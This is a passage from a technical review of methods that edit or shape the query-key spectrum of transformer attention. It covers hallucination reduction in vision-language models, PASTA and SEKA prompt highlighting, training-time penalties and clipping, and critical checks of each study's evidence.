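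To choose which layers to edit, Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of W_QK's squared size lies in its three leading directions. This share peaks in the early layers, at up to 36 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 71 per cent in Pixtral-12B, and is lowest in the middle third of the model. They edit every query head in that middle third, or 252 heads across nine layers in Qwen. When they removed three directions per head from Qwen's early layers or from all its layers, the captions no longer mentioned any recognisable objects. The same edit in the late layers had almost no effect on hallucination.

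They kept α at 1 and chose k separately for each model, using 3 for Qwen and Pixtral and 1 for InternVL3-8B. Computing the edit requires no data, but they chose k using the same hallucination test on which they report their results. The gains might therefore be a little smaller on new images.

### How much hallucination falls

The test, called CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with those that annotators marked in the photograph. Lower scores are better. These are the main results on 4,946 photographs, where S and T are again the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of W_QK:

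| Directions removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Leading directions of W_QK | 28.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| Random singular directions of W_QK | 31.3 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Leading directions of S | 29.5 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| Leading directions of T | 31.6 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Tiwari and colleagues report an average reduction of 4 per cent relative to the original scores. The reduction was 9 per cent for Qwen, the model they used to develop the method, 2 per cent for InternVL3 and 1 per cent for Pixtral. For Pixtral, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.85 points to a rise of 0.17, so there may be no effect. They report no interval for the full edit on the other two models. Removing only the leading directions of S from Qwen lowered its score by 2.2 points on 1,000 photographs, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.0, so the evidence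 for that model is reasonably strong.

The paper describes this score as the share of captions with an invented object, and a second score, about 65 for Qwen, as the share of mentions that are invented. These labels are probably the wrong way round. Qwen mentions about 2.5 objects per caption, so if 65 per cent of mentions were invented, the 31 per cent of captions with invented objects would need to average more than five each. With the labels swapped, 65 per cent of captions would average 1.2 invented objects, which is much more plausible.

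Qwen's captions named slightly more objects after the edit, rising from 2.54 to 2.67 per caption in a test on 2,000 photographs, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer objects. In 756 of the 4,946 photographs, the edit removed at least one invented object from the caption, added none and kept every correct one. The study doesn't report how many captions became worse in the corresponding way.

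The random control removes the same number of directions, but these are usually much weaker than the leading ones, so the total change is smaller. The control therefore can't show whether the benefit comes from the particular directions or just from a larger change. Tiwari and colleagues used a random change of matched size in another test, but they report no hallucination scores for it. They also don't compare their method with existing ways to reduce hallucination, most of which change how the model chooses each word.

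The edit's effect on general performance varied by model. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, Qwen's score fell from 51.6 to 50.8 and Pixtral's from 45.4 to 43.1, while InternVL3's rose slightly. On another general test, MME, Qwen's total fell from 2,339 to 2,293 in the main results, but a later table gives 2,344 for what appears to be the same edit. Removing six directions instead of three lowered Qwen's MMMU score further, to 47.1, and reversing three directions at full strength (α = 2) lowered it to 43.8. Combining these two changes gave the lowest hallucination score, 24.8, in a search on 500 photographs.

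### Does the symmetric part cause hallucination?

In Qwen and InternVL3, editing S alone gave about two thirds of the improvement, while editing T alone gave none. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that hallucination depends mainly on the mutual part of attention and that T carries no hallucination signal.

Their other results make the second claim doubtful. On 1,000 photographs, removing six leading directions of T lowered Qwen's score by only 0.1 points, but removing two lowered it by 1.4 and removing twelve lowered it by 1.7. In the search on 500 photographs, the best edit of T lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.2.

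The edits also don't separate S from T cleanly, because changing W_Q alone can only approximate them. Suppose the directions that W_Q reads are all perpendicular to those that W_K reads. A singular direction of W_QK with strength σ, query side a and key side b then contributes this to the score through T:

(σ/2) [(x · a)(y · b) − (x · b)(y · a)]

The second term depends on y's component along a, which the keys don't contain. Changing W_Q can therefore remove only the first term, which halves the original singular direction of W_QK. The edit meant for T becomes a weaker version of the full edit, with equal parts in S and T. In real heads the two sets of directions partly overlap, so the size of this problem is unknown. Splitting the final change to each head's query-key product into S and T would measure it.

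### What happened to attention

Tiwari and colleagues gave the original and edited Qwen the same images and the same captions, so that any difference in attention came from the edit. In the edited layers, average attention to the image hardly changed, because some heads attended to it more and others less. In the later, unedited layers, it rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

They suggest that this small increase accumulates over a long caption. But when the text was held fixed, the edit hardly changed the probability of invented objects' names and slightly lowered the probability of correct ones. No one has tested whether the extra attention to the image causes the drop in hallucination. One test would be to restore the original attention weights in the later layers while the edited model writes its captions, and see whether the invented objects return.

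### Amplifying highlighted text

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets users highlight the part of a prompt that matters most. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight on every token outside the highlighted text by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A highlighted phrase that had 10 per cent of a token's attention then gets 92 per cent.

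This is equivalent to adding ln(100), or about 4.6, to the scaled score of every highlighted token, regardless of what the token contains or which token is attending to it.

The choice of heads matters. Steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads made the model do worse on one task than not steering at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered each head separately and kept those that helped on several tasks. Steering only these heads raised the model's average score across four tasks from 67 to 95, or to 86 when they chose the heads without using the task being tested.

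Strong emphasis can also make a model neglect other information. In one task, the model had to read a biography and give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Highlighting this instruction raised GPT-J's rate of valid JSON from 29 to 92 per cent but lowered its rate of correct occupations from 25 to 19 per cent. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) describes a later variant that first prompts the model to identify the key information in the text, then steers attention towards the matching sentence, so the user doesn't have to mark it.

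In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the keys of highlighted tokens before the head computes any scores, a method they call SEKA (spectral editing key amplification). They first write three contrasting prompts around a sentence such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds". One prompt contains only the sentence, another puts a relevant question before it, and the third puts an unrelated question before it. They then record the keys of the answer, here "capital", in all three prompts.

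Let the rows of H be the n keys without a question and the rows of H₊ the corresponding keys after a relevant question. For each set of keys, SEKA computes the singular value decomposition of:

H^T H₊ / n

SEKA computes its spectrum from recorded keys, not from W_QK. It keeps the leading left singular directions whose singular values make up a chosen share γ of the total. These directions form the columns of U, and the projection P = U U^T keeps the part of a key that lies along them and removes the rest.

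For a highlighted token with vector y, SEKA replaces the key y W_K with y W_K (I + gP), where g is the gain. This multiplies the part of the key inside the subspace by 1 + g and leaves the rest unchanged. Since P is symmetric, the new score is:

x W_Q (I + gP) W_K^T y^T = x W_QK y^T + g x W_Q P W_K^T y^T

For highlighted tokens, W_QK in effect becomes W_QK + g W_Q P W_K^T, while all other tokens keep the original matrix. This expression leaves out rotary embeddings and any normalisation of the keys.

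The additions to all the scores in a text also form a low-rank matrix. Let the rows of Q be all the queries, and let K_h contain the original keys of the highlighted tokens, with rows of zeros for the others. Before scaling, the added scores are:

B = g Q P K_h^T = g (QU)(K_h U)^T

QU and K_h U each have one column per direction in the subspace, so the rank of B is at most the number of directions.

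Unlike PASTA's bonus, this addition can be negative. Suppose a highlighted token has the key (3, 4), P keeps only the first coordinate and g is 0.5. The key becomes (4.5, 4). This raises the token's score from 10 to 13 for a query of (2, 1), but lowers it from −2 to −5 for a query of (−2, 1).

The full method adds a second projection, learned from the prompts with unrelated questions, and halves the combined change. The researchers set the second projection's gain to zero in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so the change usually comes from the first projection alone.

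### Do the learned directions matter?

It is unclear whether the subspace represents relevance. If the question had no effect on the keys, H and H₊ would be identical, and the method would find only the directions in which keys are usually large. In some tests γ was as high as 0.998, so P might keep nearly all of a typical key, and the edit would then do little more than lengthen it.

Li and colleagues tested the learned directions against random ones. In CounterFact, one of their tasks, a prompt states an old fact and then a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett used to be a basketball player and now plays baseball. The steering methods highlight the new fact. A model succeeds if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. These are the success rates in per cent:

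| Model | No steering | PASTA | SEKA with random directions | SEKA | Adaptive SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 96.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 92.5 |

In four of the five models, random directions produced 79 to 95 per cent of SEKA's improvement. The learned directions account for most of the gain only in Gemma3-12B. A likely reason random directions help is that projecting a key onto them preserves part of its dot product with any query. If a query already gives a highlighted token a positive score, adding the projection will usually raise that score.

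Choosing the right heads can matter more than choosing the right directions. SEKA edits only the heads where the answer's key vector changes a lot when the question changes from unrelated to relevant. In a task that asks the model to replace "she" and "he" with "they", using random directions in the selected heads lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 93 to 90, while using random directions in every head lowered it to 42.

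The advantage over simpler methods also depends on the task. When models had to identify a person's occupation from a biography, SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 79.8 to 91.0 per cent, compared with 89.6 for PASTA. But putting asterisks around the key sentence worked slightly better than SEKA for Qwen3-14B, as did PASTA for Gemma3-12B. On the pronoun task, the Qwen models already scored at least 93 without steering, while Gemma3-4B improved from 41 to 82 with SEKA and to 94 with the adaptive version.

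The researchers tuned SEKA's settings separately for each model and task. For Gemma3-12B on the pronoun task, the gain that worked best was negative, so SEKA shrank part of each highlighted key instead of amplifying it. This is further reason to doubt that the subspace simply represents relevance.

### The adaptive version

AdaSEKA, the adaptive version, learns a separate subspace from each of four datasets and combines them according to the prompt. It takes the query q of the prompt's last token and computes this for each subspace:

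a = Σ σ_i (q · u_i), summed over the five leading directions

AdaSEKA divides these values by the largest absolute value among the four, then uses them as weights in a sum of the four projections. Two of the datasets are the training sets of CounterFact and the biography task, so the method has an advantage on tests of the same kind.

The formula also has a flaw, because it depends on the sign of u_i, which a singular value decomposition doesn't fix. Reversing both u_i and its partner v_i leaves the decomposed matrix and the projection unchanged, but it changes the sign of q · u_i. If the software reversed all the directions of one subspace, AdaSEKA would subtract that subspace's projection instead of adding it. The good results may therefore depend on arbitrary signs in the stored directions. Squaring q · u_i would remove this dependence, but the weights could then never be negative.

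### Speed and memory

Li and colleagues measured the cost on Qwen3-8B, with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory for ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |

PASTA is slow because it has to store and edit the full matrix of attention weights, which fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores. SEKA changes only the keys, so it can use this software.

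PASTA's edit doesn't inherently require this overhead, though. PASTA adds a constant to certain scores, so ordinary attention software could compute the same result if every query had an extra coordinate of 1 and every highlighted key had an extra coordinate equal to that constant times √d_k. Li and colleagues didn't test such a version.

### Permanent and temporary edits

The hallucination edit needs no instructions from the user and adds no computation once it is in the weights. However, it applies to every prompt, whether the model's general expectations would cause errors or help. SEKA doesn't change the weights and acts only on marked tokens, but someone has to know which tokens to mark.

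Models often do worse when the passage they need is in the middle of a long text. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Highlighting roughly the middle 20 improved accuracy when the answer was in the middle and, with a suitable number of edited heads, did so without much loss when it was at the beginning or end. Highlighting all 30 helped mainly when the answer was at the beginning or end and could reduce accuracy when it was in the middle, so highlighting is most useful when it is selective.

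Even a temporary edit can be hard to reverse mid-answer. Models store the keys of earlier tokens for reuse, and the changed attention has already affected the keys in later layers. Removing the emphasis completely would require processing the prompt again. SEKA's edit also affects every query head that shares a highlighted key. The hallucination edit avoids this by changing only W_Q.

None of these studies tests whether users can make a model ignore marked text. Reversing PASTA's bonus would reliably lower attention to that text in the steered heads, but a negative gain in SEKA could raise it instead, because the added score can be positive or negative.

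### Why removal is sometimes harmless

The hallucination edit removes leading directions with modest side effects, while Shihab and colleagues found that a similar deletion severely damaged multi-step reasoning. The two main experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hallucination edit | Deletion that damaged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Edited layers | middle third, where leading directions hold the smallest share | nine layers with strong leading directions |
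| Removed per head | 3 of 128 directions of W_QK | 2 of 128 directions from W_Q and from W_K |
| Strength | complete removal | complete removal |
| Main tests | image captions and questions about images | maths and other multi-step problems |

The number of directions doesn't explain the difference. The type of language model probably doesn't either, because Shihab and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from the same family. Its score on GSM8K fell by 20.9 points, compared with 1.2 after random changes.

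The choice of layers is a better explanation. Shihab and colleagues edited layers where a few directions dominate, and their deletion removed 31 to 41 per cent of the edited matrices' squared size. Tiwari and colleagues avoided such layers. When they did edit Qwen's early layers, where three directions hold up to 36 per cent of W_QK, the captions collapsed. The percentages are only roughly comparable because they refer to different matrices, but they suggest that the damage depends on how much of the matrix an edit removes.

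The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test different abilities. Tiwari and colleagues report no results on GSM8K or similar problems, and Shihab and colleagues did not test vision-language models. A vision-language model could write better captions while getting worse at reasoning, just as Llama still predicted ordinary text well while failing many more maths problems. The vision-language model's MMMU score offers some evidence on this, but many MMMU questions may depend more on recognition or knowledge than on keeping track of several quantities.

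Testing both edits on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with captions and maths problems, would show whether the same change both reduces hallucination and damages reasoning. Applying each edit to both sets of layers, with random changes of equal size as controls, would separate the effect of which layers are edited from the effect of which directions are changed.

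## What happens when the spectrum is shaped during training?

Changing the spectrum during training can make attention sharper or more even, depending on the spectrum's size (how large its values are overall) and shape (how unequal they are). In small language models, a penalty that shrank W_QK made attention more even, while concentrating the key matrix's strength in fewer directions made it sharper. Methods for stabilising larger models mostly control the spectrum's size. There is good evidence that some of these methods work, but less evidence about why.

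### When does attention localise?

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, asked which tokens influence W_QK during training. They replaced the softmax with straight lines. For a text of T tokens, the approximate attention weight on token i is:

(1 + s_i − s̄) / T, cut off at 0 and 1

Here s_i is the token's scaled score and s̄ is the average over all tokens. Beyond the cut-offs, a small change in the score doesn't change the weight, so the token contributes no training signal to W_QK. A token's signal propagation probability is the chance, over random texts, that its approximate weight lies between the cut-offs. Attention is "localised" in this sense if this probability is high at only a few positions, and "uniform" if it is similar at all positions.

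To calculate these probabilities, Bao and colleagues assume that a text is a random walk, in which each token's vector equals the previous one plus a random step. Nearby tokens are therefore similar, and vectors tend to get longer as the text goes on. The last token is the query, and W_QK is symmetric. (For other matrices, they suggest using the symmetric part S.) Suppose the steps have a variance of one in every direction, and the model divides scores by √d, where d is the length of a token's vector. For a token at relative position θ, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the mean approximate weight is:

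(θ − ½) r, where r = Σ λ_i / √d

The paper gives the variance as (2θ² + 7/12) Σ λ_i² / d. The algebra seems to have lost a −2θ term, and the first factor should be 2θ² − 2θ + 7/12. This doesn't affect the main result, which describes what happens as the variance approaches zero.

In that limit, only tokens whose mean lies between 0 and 1 send a signal. If r is 5.12, these are the tokens between 50 and 70 per cent of the way through the text. If r is between 0 and 2, they are all the tokens in the second half. If the eigenvalues add up to zero, all positions have similar probabilities. If the sum of their squares is very large, the signal vanishes everywhere.

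Localisation therefore requires many eigenvalues clustered around a non-zero mean, so that their sum is large but the sum of their squares is small. For example, 128 eigenvalues of 0.1 have the same sum as a single eigenvalue of 12.8, but their squares add up to 1.28 instead of 164. An ordinary GPT-2 head cannot have such a spectrum, because most of its eigenvalues are zero and half of the rest are negative. Bao and colleagues' experiments avoided this limit by using a single head as wide as the token vector.

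The approximation is also accurate only when scores barely differ, but in the localised case they differ a lot. With r = 5.12 and little random variation, each token's scaled score is about 5.12 higher than the previous token's. An ordinary softmax would then put about 99 per cent of the attention on the last token, not on tokens just past the middle. The theory therefore predicts poorly where a real head attends.

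### How localised attention can have high entropy

Localisation in this sense is different from low entropy. It concerns the signal propagation probability, which describes how often a position affects training across many texts, while entropy describes how evenly a token spreads its attention in one text.

Suppose every text has ten tokens. A token then sends a signal if its scaled score is at most 1 below the average and at most 9 above it. Here are two possible heads:

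| Scaled scores in each text | Positions that send a signal | Entropy (maximum 2.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 for the last five tokens, 0 for the others | the last five | 1.93 |
| 9 for one randomly placed token, 0 for the others | all ten | 0.01 |

The first head is more localised by Bao and colleagues' definition, but its attention is much more even.

Their theoretical argument for high entropy is that, for a fixed sum of eigenvalues, reducing the sum of squares limits how strong the matrix can be. One step assumes that the trace is at least as large as the largest singular value. This can fail when eigenvalues have mixed signs. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and −1 sum to 1, but the largest singular value is 2. The conclusion doesn't need this step, though, because no singular value can exceed the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

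### The LocAteR penalty

To test the theory, Bao and colleagues added a penalty called LocAteR (localised attention regularisation) to the training loss:

κ₁ |W_QK|² + κ₂ (tr(W_QK) − 1)²

The first term penalises the sum of the squared singular values. The second pulls the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, towards 1. Together they favour a small matrix with similar eigenvalues.

They trained one-layer, one-head transformers on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with token vectors of length 128 and texts of 64 tokens. They kept κ₁ at 100 and varied κ₂ from 0 to 1. As κ₂ increased, the spectrum became smaller, attention entropy rose and perplexity improved. The trends were similar in models with three and six layers and those with vectors of length 32. With the penalty, a few positions stood out as sending a signal throughout training, but they did not form the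 single block that the random-walk theory predicts.

The smaller spectrum is surprising, because κ₂ multiplies the trace term and the penalty on size was the same in every run. On its own, the penalty would reduce W_QK to zero when κ₂ is 0 and to about 0.0044 times the identity matrix when κ₂ is 1. With κ₂ at 1, a token with a squared length of 128 would then have a scaled score of about 0.05 with itself, so attention would be almost uniform.

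We would therefore expect high entropy if the penalty has a strong effect. The better perplexity is harder to interpret, because the penalty might improve attention or might only keep the head from overfitting a small data set. Bao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and they acknowledge that they don't know why localisation would improve performance. They also list the random-walk assumption and the restriction of the theory to one layer as limitations.

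### Changing the key spectrum

In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) changed the spectrum of W_K during training. They first trained 36 small models without interventions, using three depths, three ways to initialise the query and key weights, and four random seeds. The models had 4 to 8 million parameters and learned to predict WikiText-103 one character at a time.

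Gupta and colleagues tracked the spread of the queries and keys using the participation ratio of their covariance eigenvalues. Averaging over seeds gave 54 trajectories, one for each layer of each type of model. The queries' participation ratio rose in 49 of them, the keys' fell in 50, and the gap between the two widened in all 54.

In the 36 trajectories from models whose query and key weights did not start out equal, the keys contracted more in layers where the spectrum of the score matrix QK^T narrowed more, with a correlation of 0.84. Narrowing of that spectrum had a correlation of 0.77 with falling attention entropy. These results suggest that contracting keys narrow the score spectrum, which then sharpens attention, but correlations can't show which change causes which.

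For the interventions, Gupta and colleagues trained eight-layer models for 15 epochs with five seeds:

- To contract the key spectrum, they multiplied every singular value of W_K after the largest 32 by 0.05, then renormalised the matrix. They repeated this every 100 training steps.
- To clamp it, they reset the singular values of W_K to their initial values every 100 steps but let the singular directions change.
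- To freeze the keys or queries, they restored the whole of W_K or W_Q to its initial state after every step.
- In the rotation condition, W_Q and W_K started out equal, and a single rotation of W_K after the start of epoch 3 separated them.

These are the averages at the end of training:

| Intervention | Entropy | Standard deviation of scores | Effective rank of QK^T | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
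| None | 2.19 | 4.43 | 9.71 | 1.207 |
| Key spectrum contracted | 2.08 | 5.41 | 6.03 | 1.227 |
| Key spectrum clamped | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.13 | 1.216 |
| Keys frozen | 2.60 | 3.21 | 10.83 | 1.217 |
| Queries frozen | 2.55 | 3.59 | 9.35 | 1.220 |
| Keys rotated after an equal start | 1.74 | 5.07 | 9.92 | 1.212 |

Effective rank, like the participation ratio, measures how many directions share a spectrum's strength. For each of the first three interventions, entropy, score variation and effective rank each changed in a consistent direction across all five seeds. This is good evidence that changing W_K affects attention in these models. But sharper attention did not improve the models. The contracted models had the highest loss, although the differences were small.

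Freezing the queries had nearly the same effect on entropy as freezing the keys, which is hard to explain by the key spectrum alone. It also slightly lowered the effective rank of QK^T while raising entropy, which contradicts the proposed chain. Across the six rows, entropy follows the standard deviation of the scores much more closely than it follows the effective rank.

The rotation produced by far the lowest entropy, even though it leaves every singular value of W_K unchanged. But the rotated models started from equal query and key weights, while the models without an intervention started from independent ones, and this might account for much of the difference in entropy. A fair test would compare the rotated models with models that start from equal weights but aren't rotated.

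Clamping and freezing also hold W_K at its initial size, so they affect more than the shape of the key spectrum. If W_K normally grows during training, keeping it small would by itself produce smaller scores and more even attention. An experiment could separate the two effects by restoring only the matrix's total size in some models and only the ratios between its singular values in others.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in public checkpoints (saved stages of training) from six larger models. The gap between queries and keys grew over training in only one, the smallest Pythia model. In GPT-2 small, it grew sharply at first and then shrank, so the 36 small models may show only an early phase of training. Narrower keys were linked to a narrower score matrix, and a narrower score matrix to lower entropy, in GPT-2 and all three Pythia models but in neither SmolLM2 model.

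### Size and shape

LocAteR raised entropy and forced contraction lowered it, even though both appear to "concentrate" a spectrum. The results conflict partly because the word is used in two ways. Bao and colleagues use it to mean that the spectrum's values cluster around the same number, while Shihab and colleagues, in their work on leading directions, use it to mean that a few values dominate the rest. Forced contraction also produces this second kind of spectrum.

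LocAteR shrinks the matrix, while forced contraction weakens most of the matrix's directions and then renormalises it. If renormalising restores the original size, the directions that weren't weakened become stronger than before.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a head has a diagonal query-key matrix with values 2 and 1. The current token has coordinates (1, 1) and can attend to token A at (1, 0) or token B at (0, 1), so its scores are 2 and 1. Ignoring further scaling, the possible edits give:

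| Edit | Singular values | Sum of squares | Participation ratio | Weights on A and B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 5 | 1.47 | 73% and 27% | 0.58 |
| Halve both | 1 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 62% and 38% | 0.66 |
| Weaken the second, restore the size | 2.24 and 0.06 | 5 | 1.00 | 90% and 10% | 0.33 |
| Make both equal, keep the size | 1.58 and 1.58 | 5 | 2.00 | 50% and 50% | 0.69 |

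LocAteR combines the second and fourth rows, while forced contraction resembles the third.

The effect of shape depends on the tokens, though. If the current token were at (0, 1), its original scores would be 0 for A and 1 for B. The edit in the third row would reduce B's score to 0.06, making attention almost even instead of sharper. Forced contraction probably sharpened attention in the small models because their queries and keys vary most along the strong directions. Scores varied more after contraction, which fits this explanation.

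### Entropy collapse and spectral reparameterisation

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech and text. When entropy fell close to zero, which they call entropy collapse, the loss often oscillated or diverged.

To test whether sharp attention can cause the instability, the researchers multiplied all attention scores in a vision transformer by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, entropy dropped almost to zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50 instead, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than an unchanged one. Only the early change pushed the loss function's curvature past the level at which training tends to diverge. This shows that a sudden, very large increase in scores can destabilise training,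 though it doesn't show that every natural collapse works this way.

Zhai and colleagues also prove a minimum for entropy. Let s be the largest singular value of W_QK multiplied by the largest singular value of XX^T, where the rows of X are the token vectors. With β = exp(−s √(T/(T − 1))), the entropy of any token's attention is at least:

ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + s √(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

For 64 tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.16. The guaranteed minimum falls from 4.14 when s is 1 to 1.80 when s is 5 and 0.03 when s is 10. A strong W_QK therefore allows attention to collapse but doesn't force it to. The guarantee is also too weak for most trained models. A normalised vector in GPT-2 small has a squared length of about 768, so the largest singular value of XX^T is at least that large. Even after division by 8, a W_QK with a largest singular value of 1 gives an s of at least 96, which makes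 the guaranteed minimum practically zero.

Their method for preventing collapse, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with:

γ W / σ(W)

Here σ(W) is the largest singular value of W, and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The largest singular value of the new matrix is the absolute value of γ. Dividing by σ(W) scales all singular values by the same factor, so it controls the size of the spectrum without directly changing its shape.

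σReparam changes how quickly the matrix's largest singular value can grow, but doesn't cap it, because γ can grow as large as training makes it. Zhai and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, a typical training step with the Adam optimiser can change the largest singular value of a square matrix by an amount proportional to the square root of its width. Quadrupling the width would then double the change. With σReparam, the change depends instead on the step size of γ, which is the same for any width.

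In a test of eight training configurations for a vision transformer, seven diverged with the standard method. All eight converged with σReparam, with an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent on ImageNet. In a related comparison, accuracy was 82.2 per cent with σReparam, which learns γ, and 69.8 per cent with γ fixed at 1, which limits the matrix permanently.

However, these experiments applied σReparam to all linear layers and also removed the usual normalisation layers. They are strong evidence that the combined changes make training more stable, but they don't isolate the effect of reparameterising the query and key matrices.

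### Clipping large scores

QK-Clip intervenes only when attention scores become too large. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used it with Muon to train a language model with about a trillion parameters. Muon is an optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. It trains models efficiently but can let attention scores grow out of control.

The rule from Kimi's announcement of the model compares the largest score m in a training step with a threshold t. It then computes:

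η = min(t / m, 1)

and multiplies W_Q by η^α and W_K by η^(1−α). The choice of α determines how the two matrices share the change. If the largest score is 400, the threshold is 100 and α is ½, the rule halves both matrices and divides all scores by four. A token that scores 10 below the strongest one would then score only 2.5 below it. With just these two tokens, the weaker one's share of attention would rise from 0.005 to 7.6 per cent.

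*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a technical blog post, explains that K2 applies the clipping rule to each head separately, so heads with moderate scores stay unchanged. Clipping multiplies every singular value of W_QK by η, so their ratios don't change. It also works equally well at every distance between tokens, because rotary embeddings don't affect a change in overall scale. Unlike LocAteR, it adds nothing to the training loss and doesn't favour any particular arrangement of eigenvalues.

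Kimi reports that K2, trained with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens, had no loss spikes. We can't tell from one run what would have happened without clipping, but *DriveZero* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that tested this. Its vision model for self-driving cars had loss spikes without QK-Clip and none with it. The clipping threshold was 1,000, ten times the value Bai and colleagues used for K2.

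A large score isn't always a sign of trouble. In *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), the largest score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 4,800 before fine-tuning, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. These heads attend to attention sinks, and their high scores come from learned constants in the queries and keys. The largest score changed by no more than 1 per cent during fine-tuning, so clipping at 100 would have altered about 27 heads without preventing any growth.

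In experiments with models of about 100 million parameters, *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) found that QK-Clip was not enough to keep training stable at high learning rates. Lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights controlled the largest attention scores, as did query-key normalisation.

Query-key normalisation rescales the queries and keys themselves. The version in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) has no learned parameters and scales each vector so that the squares of its entries average one. With a head width of 64, no scaled score can then exceed 8. Doubling W_Q has practically no effect because the normalisation cancels it. Attention therefore still depends on the spectrum's shape, but no longer on its overall size.

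### Adding a fixed matrix

Spectral conditioning aims to change the shape of the spectrum. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*, prove that high condition numbers in W_Q, W_K and W_V raise an upper bound on the condition number of the attention layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in these weights. Gradient-based training tends to work less well when the Jacobian's condition number is high. The method works on the separate spectra of W_Q and W_K, which affect how the head learns even though they don't determine attention.

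Ideally, the method would add a matrix's largest singular value to all of its singular values. Singular values of 3 and 0.01 would become 6 and 3.01, reducing the condition number from 300 to just under 2. This would require a singular value decomposition at every training step, so the method instead adds 10J, which stays fixed throughout training. J is a matrix with ones on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

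Spectral conditioning raised the accuracy of five vision transformers on ImageNet by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points, averaged over five seeds. It also raised a small BERT model's average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, from 78.6 to 79.4. The condition numbers of the weights and of the Jacobian fell as intended. All the models had roughly 100 million parameters or fewer.

Better conditioning might not be the only reason for the gains. The new query-key matrix is:

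(W_Q + 10J)(W_K + 10J)^T = W_QK + 10 (W_Q J^T + J W_K^T) + 100 J J^T

The last term adds 100 times the dot product of the two tokens' coordinates in the positions covered by J. For a head of width 64 and coordinates of typical size 1, this raises a token's score with itself by about 6,400, or 800 after scaling. The scaled score between unrelated tokens would typically change by about 100 in either direction. By this estimate, each token would attend almost entirely to itself and its copies at the start of training.

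The head can learn to cancel the added matrices, so they don't limit what it can eventually compute. But they change its starting point and the effect of weight decay, which steadily pulls learned weights towards zero. With the added matrices, weight decay pulls the full query matrix towards 10J instead of zero.

Researchers could test these explanations by replacing J in the key matrix with a random matrix that also has perpendicular columns of length one. The condition numbers would stay about as low, but the added term would no longer favour same-token attention. If the gains disappeared, that would mean they depend on the early preference for copies rather than on the better-conditioned weights.

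## What do these edits do to the model's internal representations?

Editing W_QK changes how a head weights the value vectors it averages, so it can change the attention pattern greatly while barely changing the residual stream. Theory suggests that more even attention can make token vectors more similar to each other with each layer, though skip connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention layer, largely counteract this. No known study has measured a trained model's hidden states after editing only its query-key weights. The closest experiment truncated all the attention weights at once.

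### From a score to the residual stream

Let a_j be the attention weight on token j, and let z_j be that token's value vector. The head's output is the weighted average:

o = Σ a_j z_j

Suppose an edit to W_QK changes the scaled score of token j by δ_j. The value vectors in that layer stay the same. For small changes, the attention weights change by:

Δa_j ≈ a_j (δ_j − δ̄), where δ̄ = Σ a_i δ_i

*Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) derives this by differentiating the softmax. Subtracting the weighted mean δ̄ ensures that the changes add up to zero, because any attention that one token gains must come from the others. Multiplying by the value vectors gives the change in the head's output:

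Δo ≈ Σ a_j (δ_j − δ̄) z_j

*Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same result in matrix form, for a change in the queries with the keys and values held fixed.

With only two tokens, the formula reduces to:

Δo ≈ a_1 a_2 (δ_1 − δ_2)(z_1 − z_2)

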